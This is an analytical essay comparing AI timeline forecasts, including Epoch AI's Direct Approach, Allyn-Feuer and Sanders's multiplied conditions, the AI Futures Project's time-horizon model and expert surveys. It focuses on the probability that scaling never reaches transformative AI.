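In each run, Epoch AI draws the exponents α and β from normal distributions centred on 0.34 and 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The exponents are practically never zero or negative, so the gap L − E shrinks towards zero as compute grows and eventually reaches the level needed for the required text length. In the notation of the general formula, q is zero. The equation guarantees that current methods work at some scale, so Epoch AI did not have to make that judgement.

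But the gap may stop shrinking in practice. A reader raised this objection to Barnett's first post on the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, arguing that E is only the loss that one architecture approaches on one dataset and need not equal the unpredictability of human writing. Barnett accepted the point. He thought a sufficiently flexible network should come close to the true value, but said it might not, for example because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

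A very small gap in loss would break the method. With the middle values for text length and slowdown, the language model has to get within about 0.006 units of loss per token of a perfect imitator. If its loss levels off 0.01 above the imitator's, no amount of compute is enough. DeepMind estimated E at 1.69, while Epoch AI's refit of the same data gave 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. These estimates are much too coarse to detect a gap of 0.006, so they can't determine whether the requirement is 10^34 FLOP or infinite. Because the method gives only an upper bound, such a gap would remove the bound but would not prove that scaling fails.

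The scaling law might also hold perfectly without leading to good science. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, wondered whether the mathematics applies to texts that contain new discoveries, since such texts differ from everything written before them. Sempere also worried about systems that imitate people almost perfectly but occasionally make telltale mistakes, as image generators did when drawing hands.

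More generally, it is hard to infer what a system can do from its loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that predicting benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget extrapolated better than the established two-step procedure. That procedure predicts the loss from the budget and then the score from the loss, so errors in the two steps compound. They did not test the Direct Approach, which derives its second step from theory, but it also has to infer ability from loss. However, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an Epoch AI essay by Barnett, cites a 2023 study by David Owen, which found that average scores on broad collections of tasks rise smoothly with scale and that the loss predicts performance on most individual tasks fairly well.

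Data could also run out. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each. Under the scaling law, a run of 2 × 10^34 FLOP needs about half a million times as much text. Barnett expects compute to be the tighter constraint, because the need for data grows only about half as fast, and he thinks synthetic text and video could help. Epoch's model has no limit on data, and a forecaster who disagrees with him cannot add one.

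Sempere described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thought most of the uncertainty lay in whether the scaling laws would continue. The model's 91 percent by 2100 should be read this way. If there is a 25 percent chance that scaling fails, and no other route succeeds this century, the figure falls to 68 percent. The nine percent that the model leaves after 2100 doesn't help estimate the chance that scaling fails.

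### Barnett's own forecast

Barnett was much less confident than the model's probabilities imply. In his first post he wrote that the most likely outcome was that the Direct Approach would turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI. He still found it persuasive enough to adopt 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound, with a central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35.

In the May 2023 essay, Barnett centred his personal distribution for the compute requirement at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If this distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, only about 2 percent of it lies above 10^38 FLOP, which is close to the most compute that Epoch AI's median limits allow. So if compute were the only obstacle, Barnett should have been almost certain of transformative AI this century.

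Barnett's forecast gives 18 percent by 2030, 54 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Most of the remaining 22 percent must therefore come from something other than large requirements. He cites regulation, which he expected to cause substantial delay, and uncertainty about the model itself. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no major delays or disasters. His milestone is also harder to reach than the model's, because the system must also have either pushed world output or energy use at least 30 percent above its previous peak or left fewer than a billion people alive. He drew the curve with a slider tool and warned that it did not represent his beliefs exactly.

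Cotra's model also gives a 78 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, but it explicitly assigns ten of the remaining 22 points to "never." Barnett did not divide his remaining 22 points between late arrival and no arrival, so his probability of "never" could be anywhere from zero to 22 percent.

He later said that he had become a little more sceptical that transformative AI would happen at all this century, mostly because of arguments in a paper by Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. He also now thought it more likely that hardware would scale up quickly, with a training run of 10^28 FLOP before 2026 or one of 10^30 before 2030. A forecaster with a separate "never" term can record both changes by raising q and making S(t) grow faster. Epoch AI's model has an input only for the faster scaling, which raises the probability of transformative AI for every year.

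## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023): adequate algorithms as a separate condition

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treat adequate algorithms as a separate condition and multiply its probability into their forecast, whereas Epoch AI's model allows no chance that the algorithms prove inadequate. They estimate a 0.4 percent probability of transformative AGI by 2043. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent.

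### Ten conditions multiplied together

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and interpret it strictly. The systems must be doing this work on a large scale by 2043, for at most $25 an hour including robot bodies and a share of the training cost. A system as intelligent as a person that wrote bestsellers and advised governments would not count if it cost far more than that to run. Many people would call such a system transformative AI, so this milestone is harder to reach than Cotra's.

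If an outcome needs several events, its probability is a product:

P(all of them) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

The table lists their ten conditions. The fourth column is the same calculation with the algorithm condition raised to 90 percent.

| Condition, given the ones above it | By 2043 | Running product | Running product with algorithms at 90% | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
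| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 36% | not needed |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 1.1% | 90% |
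| AI-caused delay does not | 90% | 0.67% | 1.0% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% | 0.70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% | 0.63% | 95% |
| Depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% | 0.60% | 98% |
| Result | | 0.4% | 0.6% | 41% |

Raising the probability of adequate algorithms from 60 to 90 percent multiplies every later figure by 1.5. This hardly matters in absolute terms for 2043, because the other nine conditions make the product so small that even certainty about the algorithms would give only 0.67 percent. For 2100, when most of the other conditions are close to certain, raising the probability from 85 to 100 percent would increase the result from 41 to 48 percent.

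### Why 60 percent and why 40

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side". They want a method general enough to handle unusual cases without huge task-specific datasets, accurate simulations or decades of specialised engineering. They add that nobody can say precisely what is missing, or whether it is a single thing.

Their evidence comes from four tasks that looked easier than AGI but still had not been automated in 2023. Ants, with 250,000 neurons, walk as soon as they emerge as adults, while robots trained with a single neural network still tripped on flat floors. The leaders of the OpenWorm project had a map of all 302 neurons of a nematode and expected a working simulation by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but the simulated worm could not crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, of which 27 had already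 failed. In 2016 the machine-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw success as more likely because researchers had invented two of the most important network designs within the first decade of training on graphics processors, and twenty years remained. They settled on a probability of 60 percent and found it hard to defend 80 or more.

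These cases are good evidence that experts underestimate how long reliable automation takes, but they are less clearly about algorithms. The practitioner the paper quotes on radiology blames the models, but also locked-up hospital data and medical regulation, and better algorithms would not remove those last two obstacles.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40 percent chance that developers find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans. People learn most valuable skills by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, over twenty or thirty years. An AI chef that had to taste each soufflé before improving the next could not make a hundred faster than a human chef. If AGI learned this way and arrived shortly before 2043, AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest three possible shortcuts: realistic simulations of every job, huge recordings of people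 at work, or many copies that practise in parallel and update a shared model. They think success is unlikely because game-playing systems that learned from their own play beat those that learned from even the best records of human games. They add that 40 percent may be too high.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented at length on the paper, did not see why learning time should be an obstacle. He argued that a person can learn most physical skills in ten years, and that developers already run many copies of a system in parallel. Existing methods seem to need about 10,000 sequential rounds of practice, or a little over a year for a one-hour task. Sanders replied that the bottleneck is contact with the real world, since self-driving companies could not learn everything from simulation and had to put fleets on the road. He was open to a higher estimate, though Allyn-Feuer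 was more negative.

The condition also depends on when the algorithms arrive. If they exist by 2038, developers have four or five years for training. Sanders agreed that learning time would not have been an obstacle if the algorithms had existed in 2023. The fourth column of the table therefore understates the change for anyone who chooses 90 percent because they expect the algorithms early. If that person also raised the 40 percent to 80, the result would be 1.2 percent.

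### What more compute cannot buy

Two of the conditions in the product concern compute. The $25 condition covers the cost of running a system, whereas Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI consider training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Cotra's figure. An AGI that needed as much would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put 80 percent on a requirement within four orders of magnitude of the brain's and 20 percent on one outside that range. The other condition, on chips and power, covers whether manufacturers can build enough hardware.

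If computation became free and unlimited, those two conditions would rise to 100 percent and the forecast would rise from 0.4 to 5.4 percent. It could go no higher, because the 60 and 40 percent factors would still be in the product. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had instead expressed the same doubt as a tail of very large compute requirements, unlimited compute would have met all of them.

This only makes sense if algorithms are a separate question from the amount of compute, and Christiano doubts that they are. He thinks the two can mostly substitute for each other. He guesses that, with far more compute and some fiddling, researchers could have used the methods of 2013 to do more or less anything machine learning did in 2023.

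### What the 60 percent is a probability of

Christiano first asked what event the 60 percent refers to. If it is the chance that algorithms could produce AGI at all, the remaining 40 percent is the chance that no algorithm known in 2043 would work, however much time and compute it had. He found that surprising even for the algorithms of 2023, and assumed it was not what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant.

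Sanders said the 40 percent is the chance that by 2043 there are no algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". He thought it was reasonable to put the chance of having such algorithms by then above 60 percent, but he struggled to justify anything near 100.

The answer rules out the implausible reading but makes the 60 percent hard to separate from the conditions that follow. An algorithm that would work but needs an unrealistic amount of compute or time fails the algorithm condition. The cost condition also covers expensive algorithms, and learning time has its own condition, with a probability of 40 percent. It is hard to tell from their explanation whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count these cases twice.

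Christiano made the same point about self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the cars lack the right algorithms, have far too little compute and learn too slowly. Christiano argued that any one of these would explain why the cars were late, so the delay cannot be strong evidence for all three. He also noted that existing systems seemed to use about 10^14 FLOP per second. If driving takes a tenth of the brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate implies 10^19 or more, so they should be astonished that the cars work as well as they do. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate, because the cars still coped badly with new cities, crowded car parks and firefighters waving them through. He thought those abilities might need orders of magnitude more compute.

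Another commenter addressed the question of unlimited compute by imagining a training run of about 10^50 FLOP, a billion times Cotra's estimate for evolution, in which a huge network learns to predict all recorded human data and to play every computer game. They gave this plan a 50 percent chance of producing AGI with 2013 methods and an 80 percent chance with 2023 methods. They gave about 90 percent to the broader claim that 2023 algorithms are enough at that scale. Sanders put the chance of success on a first try at 0.0 percent, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent.

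The commenter's figures imply a probability of roughly 10 to 20 percent that scaling 2023 methods never reaches transformative AI, close to Cotra's range. Sanders's zero is not directly comparable, because he asked how the answer would change with ten tries or a decade of trial and error but did not give his own figures for those cases. Still, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that transformative AGI by 2043 needs "something new, something we don't have". If "current methods" means those of 2023, their q is therefore close to one, and the 60 percent is their probability that someone invents a replacement in time, which belongs in G(t). If "current methods" includes every invention up to the deadline, the 60 percent is 1 − q.

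### Whether the conditions belong in a product

Several readers said the paper commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who lists enough stages and gives each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at 50 percent each. But a candidate who gets through five stages probably has a better than even chance at the sixth.

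They reply that the steps are generic enough to include many routes, and that the only firm commitment is to transistor chips made in expensive factories. They also say they conditioned properly. For example, their probability for the growth of chip production would be well below 46 percent if they did not already assume that AGI was cheap to run. Conditioning lowers some of the other probabilities, since they expect more government regulation and a higher risk of war once AGI seems near. They point to their 41 percent for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a large number.

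That last argument shows that the product is not always tiny, but it is little evidence for or against the 2043 figures. Nearly all the conditions for 2100 have probabilities of 85 percent or more, so errors in conditioning hardly affect their product. Five of the conditions for 2043 have probabilities of 60 percent or below, and errors in those compound.

Conditioning also cannot fix every problem with multiplying probabilities. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its average, and answering 1 in 32 because each number has a one-half chance of being above its own. The right answer is one half. Conditional probabilities do not help if the five numbers are independent, because each still has a one-half chance given the others. The mistake is to require all five to be high when a large value of one can make up for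 a small value of another. Very efficient algorithms can similarly make up for expensive chips or a shortage of factories. Sanders replied that they had estimated over a wide range of compute needs before settling on a single figure for chip production, which partly addresses the problem. It does not help with an algorithm condition that must be met before any trade-off begins.

The list is also lopsided, because five of the ten conditions describe events that could derail progress and none describes events that could speed it up. One commenter suggested three: an international race, breakthroughs from an expensive superintelligent system, and an investment boom. If each has a 5 percent chance and any one is enough to bring transformative AGI by 2043, the forecast rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Even at 1 percent each, it exceeds 3 percent, well above the "less than 1 percent"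 in the paper's title. The commenter admitted that these numbers are probably generous, since it is harder to speed up progress that is decades behind than to delay progress that is barely on schedule. But Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had not allocated probability to such events, and that doing so was reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

### A deadline and not a "never"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible and, in some form, likely. They stress that their estimate is low because the deadline is short. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3 percent "without much thought", and he was much more open-minded about AGI within forty years than within twenty. He imagines an S-shaped probability curve that has barely begun to rise by 2043. He added that a long wait eventually becomes evidence that some hard-to-find ingredient is missing, so the chance in any given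 year falls.

They call transformative AGI "rather likely" by 2100, although their own estimate is 41 percent. Without the five derailment conditions, which have nothing to do with technology, the product for 2100 is 57 percent. The learning condition no longer applies by then because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have decades to train at human speed, and the chance that nobody has found adequate algorithms falls from 40 percent to 15. So at least 25 of the original 40 percentage points represent delay, and the other 15 include cases where someone finds adequate algorithms after 2100.

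## The AI Futures model (2025–2026): when each step costs more compute

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat adequate algorithms as a condition that researchers either meet by a deadline or miss. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has no such condition. Each advance can take more or less computation than the one before it, so a forecaster who doubts current methods can set the model so that progress gets gradually harder. The project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Its earlier model came out in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

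### From compute to task length

Cotra and Davidson took their compute requirements largely from estimates about brains and evolution. The AI Futures Project thinks METR's measurements of time horizons are now better evidence. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

The forecaster works out how the horizon has grown with effective compute and extends the trend. They then choose the horizon that would mark the "automated coder" and read off the effective compute needed to reach it. Each simulation therefore still has a compute threshold, but it comes from a benchmark trend and a judgement about the required task length.

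An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would choose over all its human software engineers if it could use only one of the two for coding. Formally, the AI working alone must be as productive as the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5 percent of the company's compute. This milestone is narrower than transformative AI. Once a company reaches it, the speed of research depends mostly on compute for experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The most relevant later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

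### How much harder each doubling gets

Let b be the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute that the next doubling of the horizon takes, and let each later doubling take d times as many as the one before. Then n doublings take

b + bd + bd² + … + bdⁿ⁻¹ = b(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

orders of magnitude, or simply bn if d is 1. The table uses b = 1. Ten doublings turn a one-hour horizon into one of 1,024 hours, about half a working year, and twenty turn it into about 500 working years.

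| d | 10 doublings (orders of magnitude) | 20 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | no limit |

If d is below one, the total can never exceed b/(1 − d), however long the task. When d is 0.9, a developer who adds ten orders of magnitude gets a system that can do tasks of any length. If d is one or more, each task length still requires a finite amount of compute, but that amount grows without limit as tasks get longer and soon exceeds what any developer could supply.

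This matches the model's parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets as effective compute grows. The value of b in the table is probably too high, though. The project counts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If horizons double every four to five and a half months, each doubling takes between 0.55 and 0.76 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

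The April 2025 model applied the same idea to calendar time. In its faster-than-exponential version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035. Tying d to compute partly fixes this problem, because a compute shortage can now delay the point at which the horizon becomes infinite.

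The project's median value of d is below one. Its main argument is that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. Someone who suspects that current methods have a ceiling doubts that premise. Even if such systems do arrive, a new method might produce them, so the old trend need not have bent upwards. The argument is good support for eventual arrival by some route, which belongs in G(t), but weaker support for a low d.

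### What the slope looks like, and what a slowdown does to it

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how the time horizon depends on training compute when algorithms stay the same. They used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

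On logarithmic scales, straight lines with one shared slope explain 91 percent of the variation within each group of measurements, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too little text for their size. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times more compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. Each doubling of the horizon therefore takes 0.66 orders of magnitude more compute, close to the rough estimate of b above. A straight line means that every doubling takes the same multiple of compute, so d is one. The points level off a little at the top, which would put d above one. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive, but neither the straight line nor the leveling off supports a value below one.

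They also fitted a curve whose slope falls as compute grows, which explains 97 percent of the variation. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added (on a logarithmic scale), so no amount of compute can take the horizon past a certain ceiling. This is a stricter limit than setting d at 1.1, under which long tasks need enormous amounts of compute but remain possible. Whitfill and colleagues use the curve only to check their forecasts, and a slight bend over four orders of magnitude is weak evidence of where a ceiling would be, if there is one.

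Their main result is that, in their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves with the compute developers spend on experiments, while new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually becomes proportional to that rate, and so does the growth rate of the horizon. If human researchers are added as a second input and their numbers keep growing as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 percent instead.

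Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On these projections, systems that complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. With the levelling curve, the delay is seven years even for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, compared with two years on the straight line.

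These delays may be too long. The baseline doubling time is seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025. At a faster pace, more milestones would come before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so automated researchers cannot speed it up in their model. The AI Futures model allows for that feedback, as Davidson's does.

A slowdown matters most when d is high. Suppose supply grows by one order of magnitude a year for five years and by 0.3 a year after that. The ten doublings in the table then take 10 years at d = 0.9, 22 years at d = 1 and 41 years at d = 1.1. If supply permanently stops growing after twelve orders of magnitude, the first two cases are unaffected, but at d = 1.1 the ten doublings never finish and the milestone is never reached.

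METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, approximates the compute supply that the AI Futures Project assumes. Physical compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, then by a factor that falls from 2 a year in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. This adds about six orders of magnitude over those 28 years, half of what the earlier rate would have added. At the 2058 rate, another factor of ten takes about a decade. One of the project's authors cited this slowdown as one reason that evidence for later dates might make the forecast less certain, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

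### How much depends on one number

Kwa's main criticism is that changing d alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to settle its value. The 2049 date corresponds to d = 1, where doublings do not get harder. Kokotajlo largely agreed and added that values above one can push the date arbitrarily far out. With his other inputs, however, d = 1 gives 2034 or 2035, or 2030 if the horizon currently doubles every four months. Another user of the online version got 2042. The effect of d depends heavily on the present doubling time and on the horizon required for an automated coder, and forecasters disagree about both.

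A participant in the discussion of Kwa's note argued that the late dates conflict with recent experience. If AI made coders 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, it was doing about 37.5 percent of the work, and a year earlier it was probably doing 20 percent at most. On an S-shaped curve rising that fast, the share would reach 95 percent in about four more years if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. This is a reasonable argument against a date of 2049, but it relies on productivity estimates, and METR has found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

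Kwa's alternative leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. In the model, the share of AI research that AI can do is an S-shaped function of effective compute that approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Once most of the work is automated, cutting the share left to people to a tenth of its size takes about 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, depending on the run, and people remain the bottleneck on that share. Although full automation never happens, the median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, and most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa calls this clearly transformative.

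A strict ceiling on automation can therefore be harmless if it is close enough to 100 percent, but under Kwa's assumptions a ceiling of 80 percent would limit the speed-up in research labour to a factor of five.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find no new way to spend resources that improves performance. His simulations include the slower growth, but the other two conditions would change the structure of the model. He spent about 15 hours on the model, based its inputs on educated guesses, and thinks nobody can test it on data from before 2026 because AI automated so little research before 2025.

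### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had cut their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80 percent horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. They did not list a change in d among their reasons.

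In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, including the disagreement over d. It added two other ways to set the compute requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which gets the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift that marks an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. Even that large an error in the starting point delays the automated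 coder by only two years, whereas moving d to one could delay it by five to twenty.

This stability comes partly from assuming a constant doubling time. An exponential eventually reaches every threshold, so the simple method cannot produce "never". One reader reasonably objected that a speed-up of human coders, however large, is not evidence that AI can work without them. Engineers who are 20 times faster may still be doing the last 5 percent of the work themselves, and an automated coder has to do that part too. The full model avoids this problem because its automation curve levels off above 100 percent, so AI can do every coding task at some finite level of compute. The project defends this assumption by arguing that people are unlikely to stay better than AI at some important coding tasks forever.

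The three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, and the project's forecasts moved slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo takes the model's date for the automated coder and subtracts a month, because events seem to be moving at about 75 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Halstead's version of the model gives 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, which he lowered to 60 and 80 percent because he found the results too confident. All these forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without delays caused by governments. Earlier forecasts were inconsistent about this.

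### Runs that never arrive

With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, the model's 90th percentile for the automated coder was 2062. Whether this limits the probability of "never" depends on how the project counts simulations that don't reach the milestone. If it places them after all the others, at most 10 percent of simulations never reach it. If it leaves them out, the percentile describes only the simulations that do. If 5 percent were left out, 2062 would be the 85.5th percentile of all simulations. The published dates are compatible with either method. Halstead's figures are easier to interpret because a probability of nearly 90 percent by 2035 leaves a little over 10 percent for later arrival and no arrival combined.

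A run can also reach the automated coder and then stall. In Lifland's December simulations, the median time from the automated coder to superintelligence was about five years. In only 38 percent of the runs did research taste improve fast enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. With the median inputs, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved, so progress depends on getting more chips at a time when their supply may be growing more slowly.

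Halstead limits how long each run can take to get from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, choosing at random between two years, five years, ten years and no limit, with equal chances. Three quarters of the runs that would have stalled therefore finish within ten years. He does this because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. That is a sensible reason to expect fewer stalls, but the change also removes most of the cases in which scaling gets partway and stops.

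The personal forecasts account for a possible ceiling only indirectly. In December, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and the chance that data runs short. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods. He took two seriously, the difficulty of learning continually after training and the amount of data that training needs, but he doubted that AI has to overcome either one before it greatly speeds up AI research. He gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. So Kokotajlo could have assigned at most 6 percent to AGI never arriving, and Lifland at most 10 percent to the automated coder never arriving. Both figures also include the chance of late arrival.

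According to the August update, the project is unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. If none does, these numbers would rise, because the coder would need an infinite horizon. That takes b/(1 − d) orders of magnitude when d is below one and is impossible when d is one or more. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance that no finite horizon is enough, and a 40 percent chance that d is at least one, should put 8 percent on "never" if the two are independent. They probably aren't, since someone who thinks long tasks require skills that short ones don't has a reason to believe both. The uplift method leaves this possibility out because its target is a finite uplift, so a forecaster who relies on it has to add that 8 percent separately.

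## What experts and recent results say about the limits of scaling

Forecasters who work with compute models tend to put a low probability on scaling never being enough. Cotra put it at ten percent, and Kokotajlo's forecast allows at most six percent. Other researchers in the field seem far more doubtful, and in the best-known survey about three quarters of respondents thought scaling was unlikely to work. But none of the surveys includes a question about the probability that scaling never works, so estimates of it have to rely more on technical arguments and the results of 2025 and 2026.

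### What the experts were asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran that survey for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the questionnaire. When asked how likely it is that scaling up current AI approaches will yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76 percent of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

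The 76 percent is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would succeed, so it can't be used as the never mass, which is the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI. It would be 76 percent whether each sceptic gave scaling a 40 percent chance of success or a 1 percent chance. Using it as the never mass in Cotra's model would give about a 21 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, which may be far below what most respondents believe.

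Respondents may also have understood the question differently. TechSpot described it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models, and The Decoder put language models in its headline. The wording covers every current approach but asks only about scaling them up. A researcher who thinks language models need a better memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to add that memory within five years. Francesca Rossi, the AAAI president who led the panel, makes a similar point in IBM's *Beyond big models*, calling for combining different approaches as well as making models bigger. Such additions usually count as ordinary algorithmic progress in compute models, so the probability this researcher assigns to never reaching transformative AI could be as low as Cotra's.

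About two thirds of the respondents to the AAAI (2025) survey were academics, who mostly don't build the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 percent answered the questions about embodied AI, AI that learns through a body, and AAAI warned readers about self-selection in those results. The results on AGI are also affected by self-selection.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a probability for a different event, which is that more than half of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. When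 the institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80 percent.

The remaining 20 percent differs from the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI. It includes AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that costs too much, a ban, and a panel that cannot agree on whether AGI exists, and it excludes cases in which current methods fail but something else succeeds by 2100. A forecaster could give scaling a 50 percent chance of never succeeding and, if it fails, give new methods a 70 percent chance of succeeding by 2100. That leaves a 15 percent chance that scaling never succeeds and new methods don't succeed by 2100, which fits within the 20. If new methods have no chance, the probability that scaling never succeeds cannot exceed 20 percent. The answer is therefore compatible with a probability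 anywhere from zero to well over half.

The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065, if it arrives before 2100. The institute's subheading omits that condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s, most of a decade after the subheading's date. This calculation is approximate because each figure is a separate median.

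This milestone may also be harder to reach than transformative AI. The same experts estimated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave a 70 percent chance of level 8 or above and a 35 percent chance of level 9 or above. The industrial revolution belongs somewhere near these levels, so the experts seem to think AI could have effects on that scale without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

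Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Definitions account for some of the differences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which describes the largest survey of AI researchers, reports a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Answers to one question could therefore imply less than a 50 percent chance by 2100, and answers to another much more, without anyone having changed their mind about scaling.

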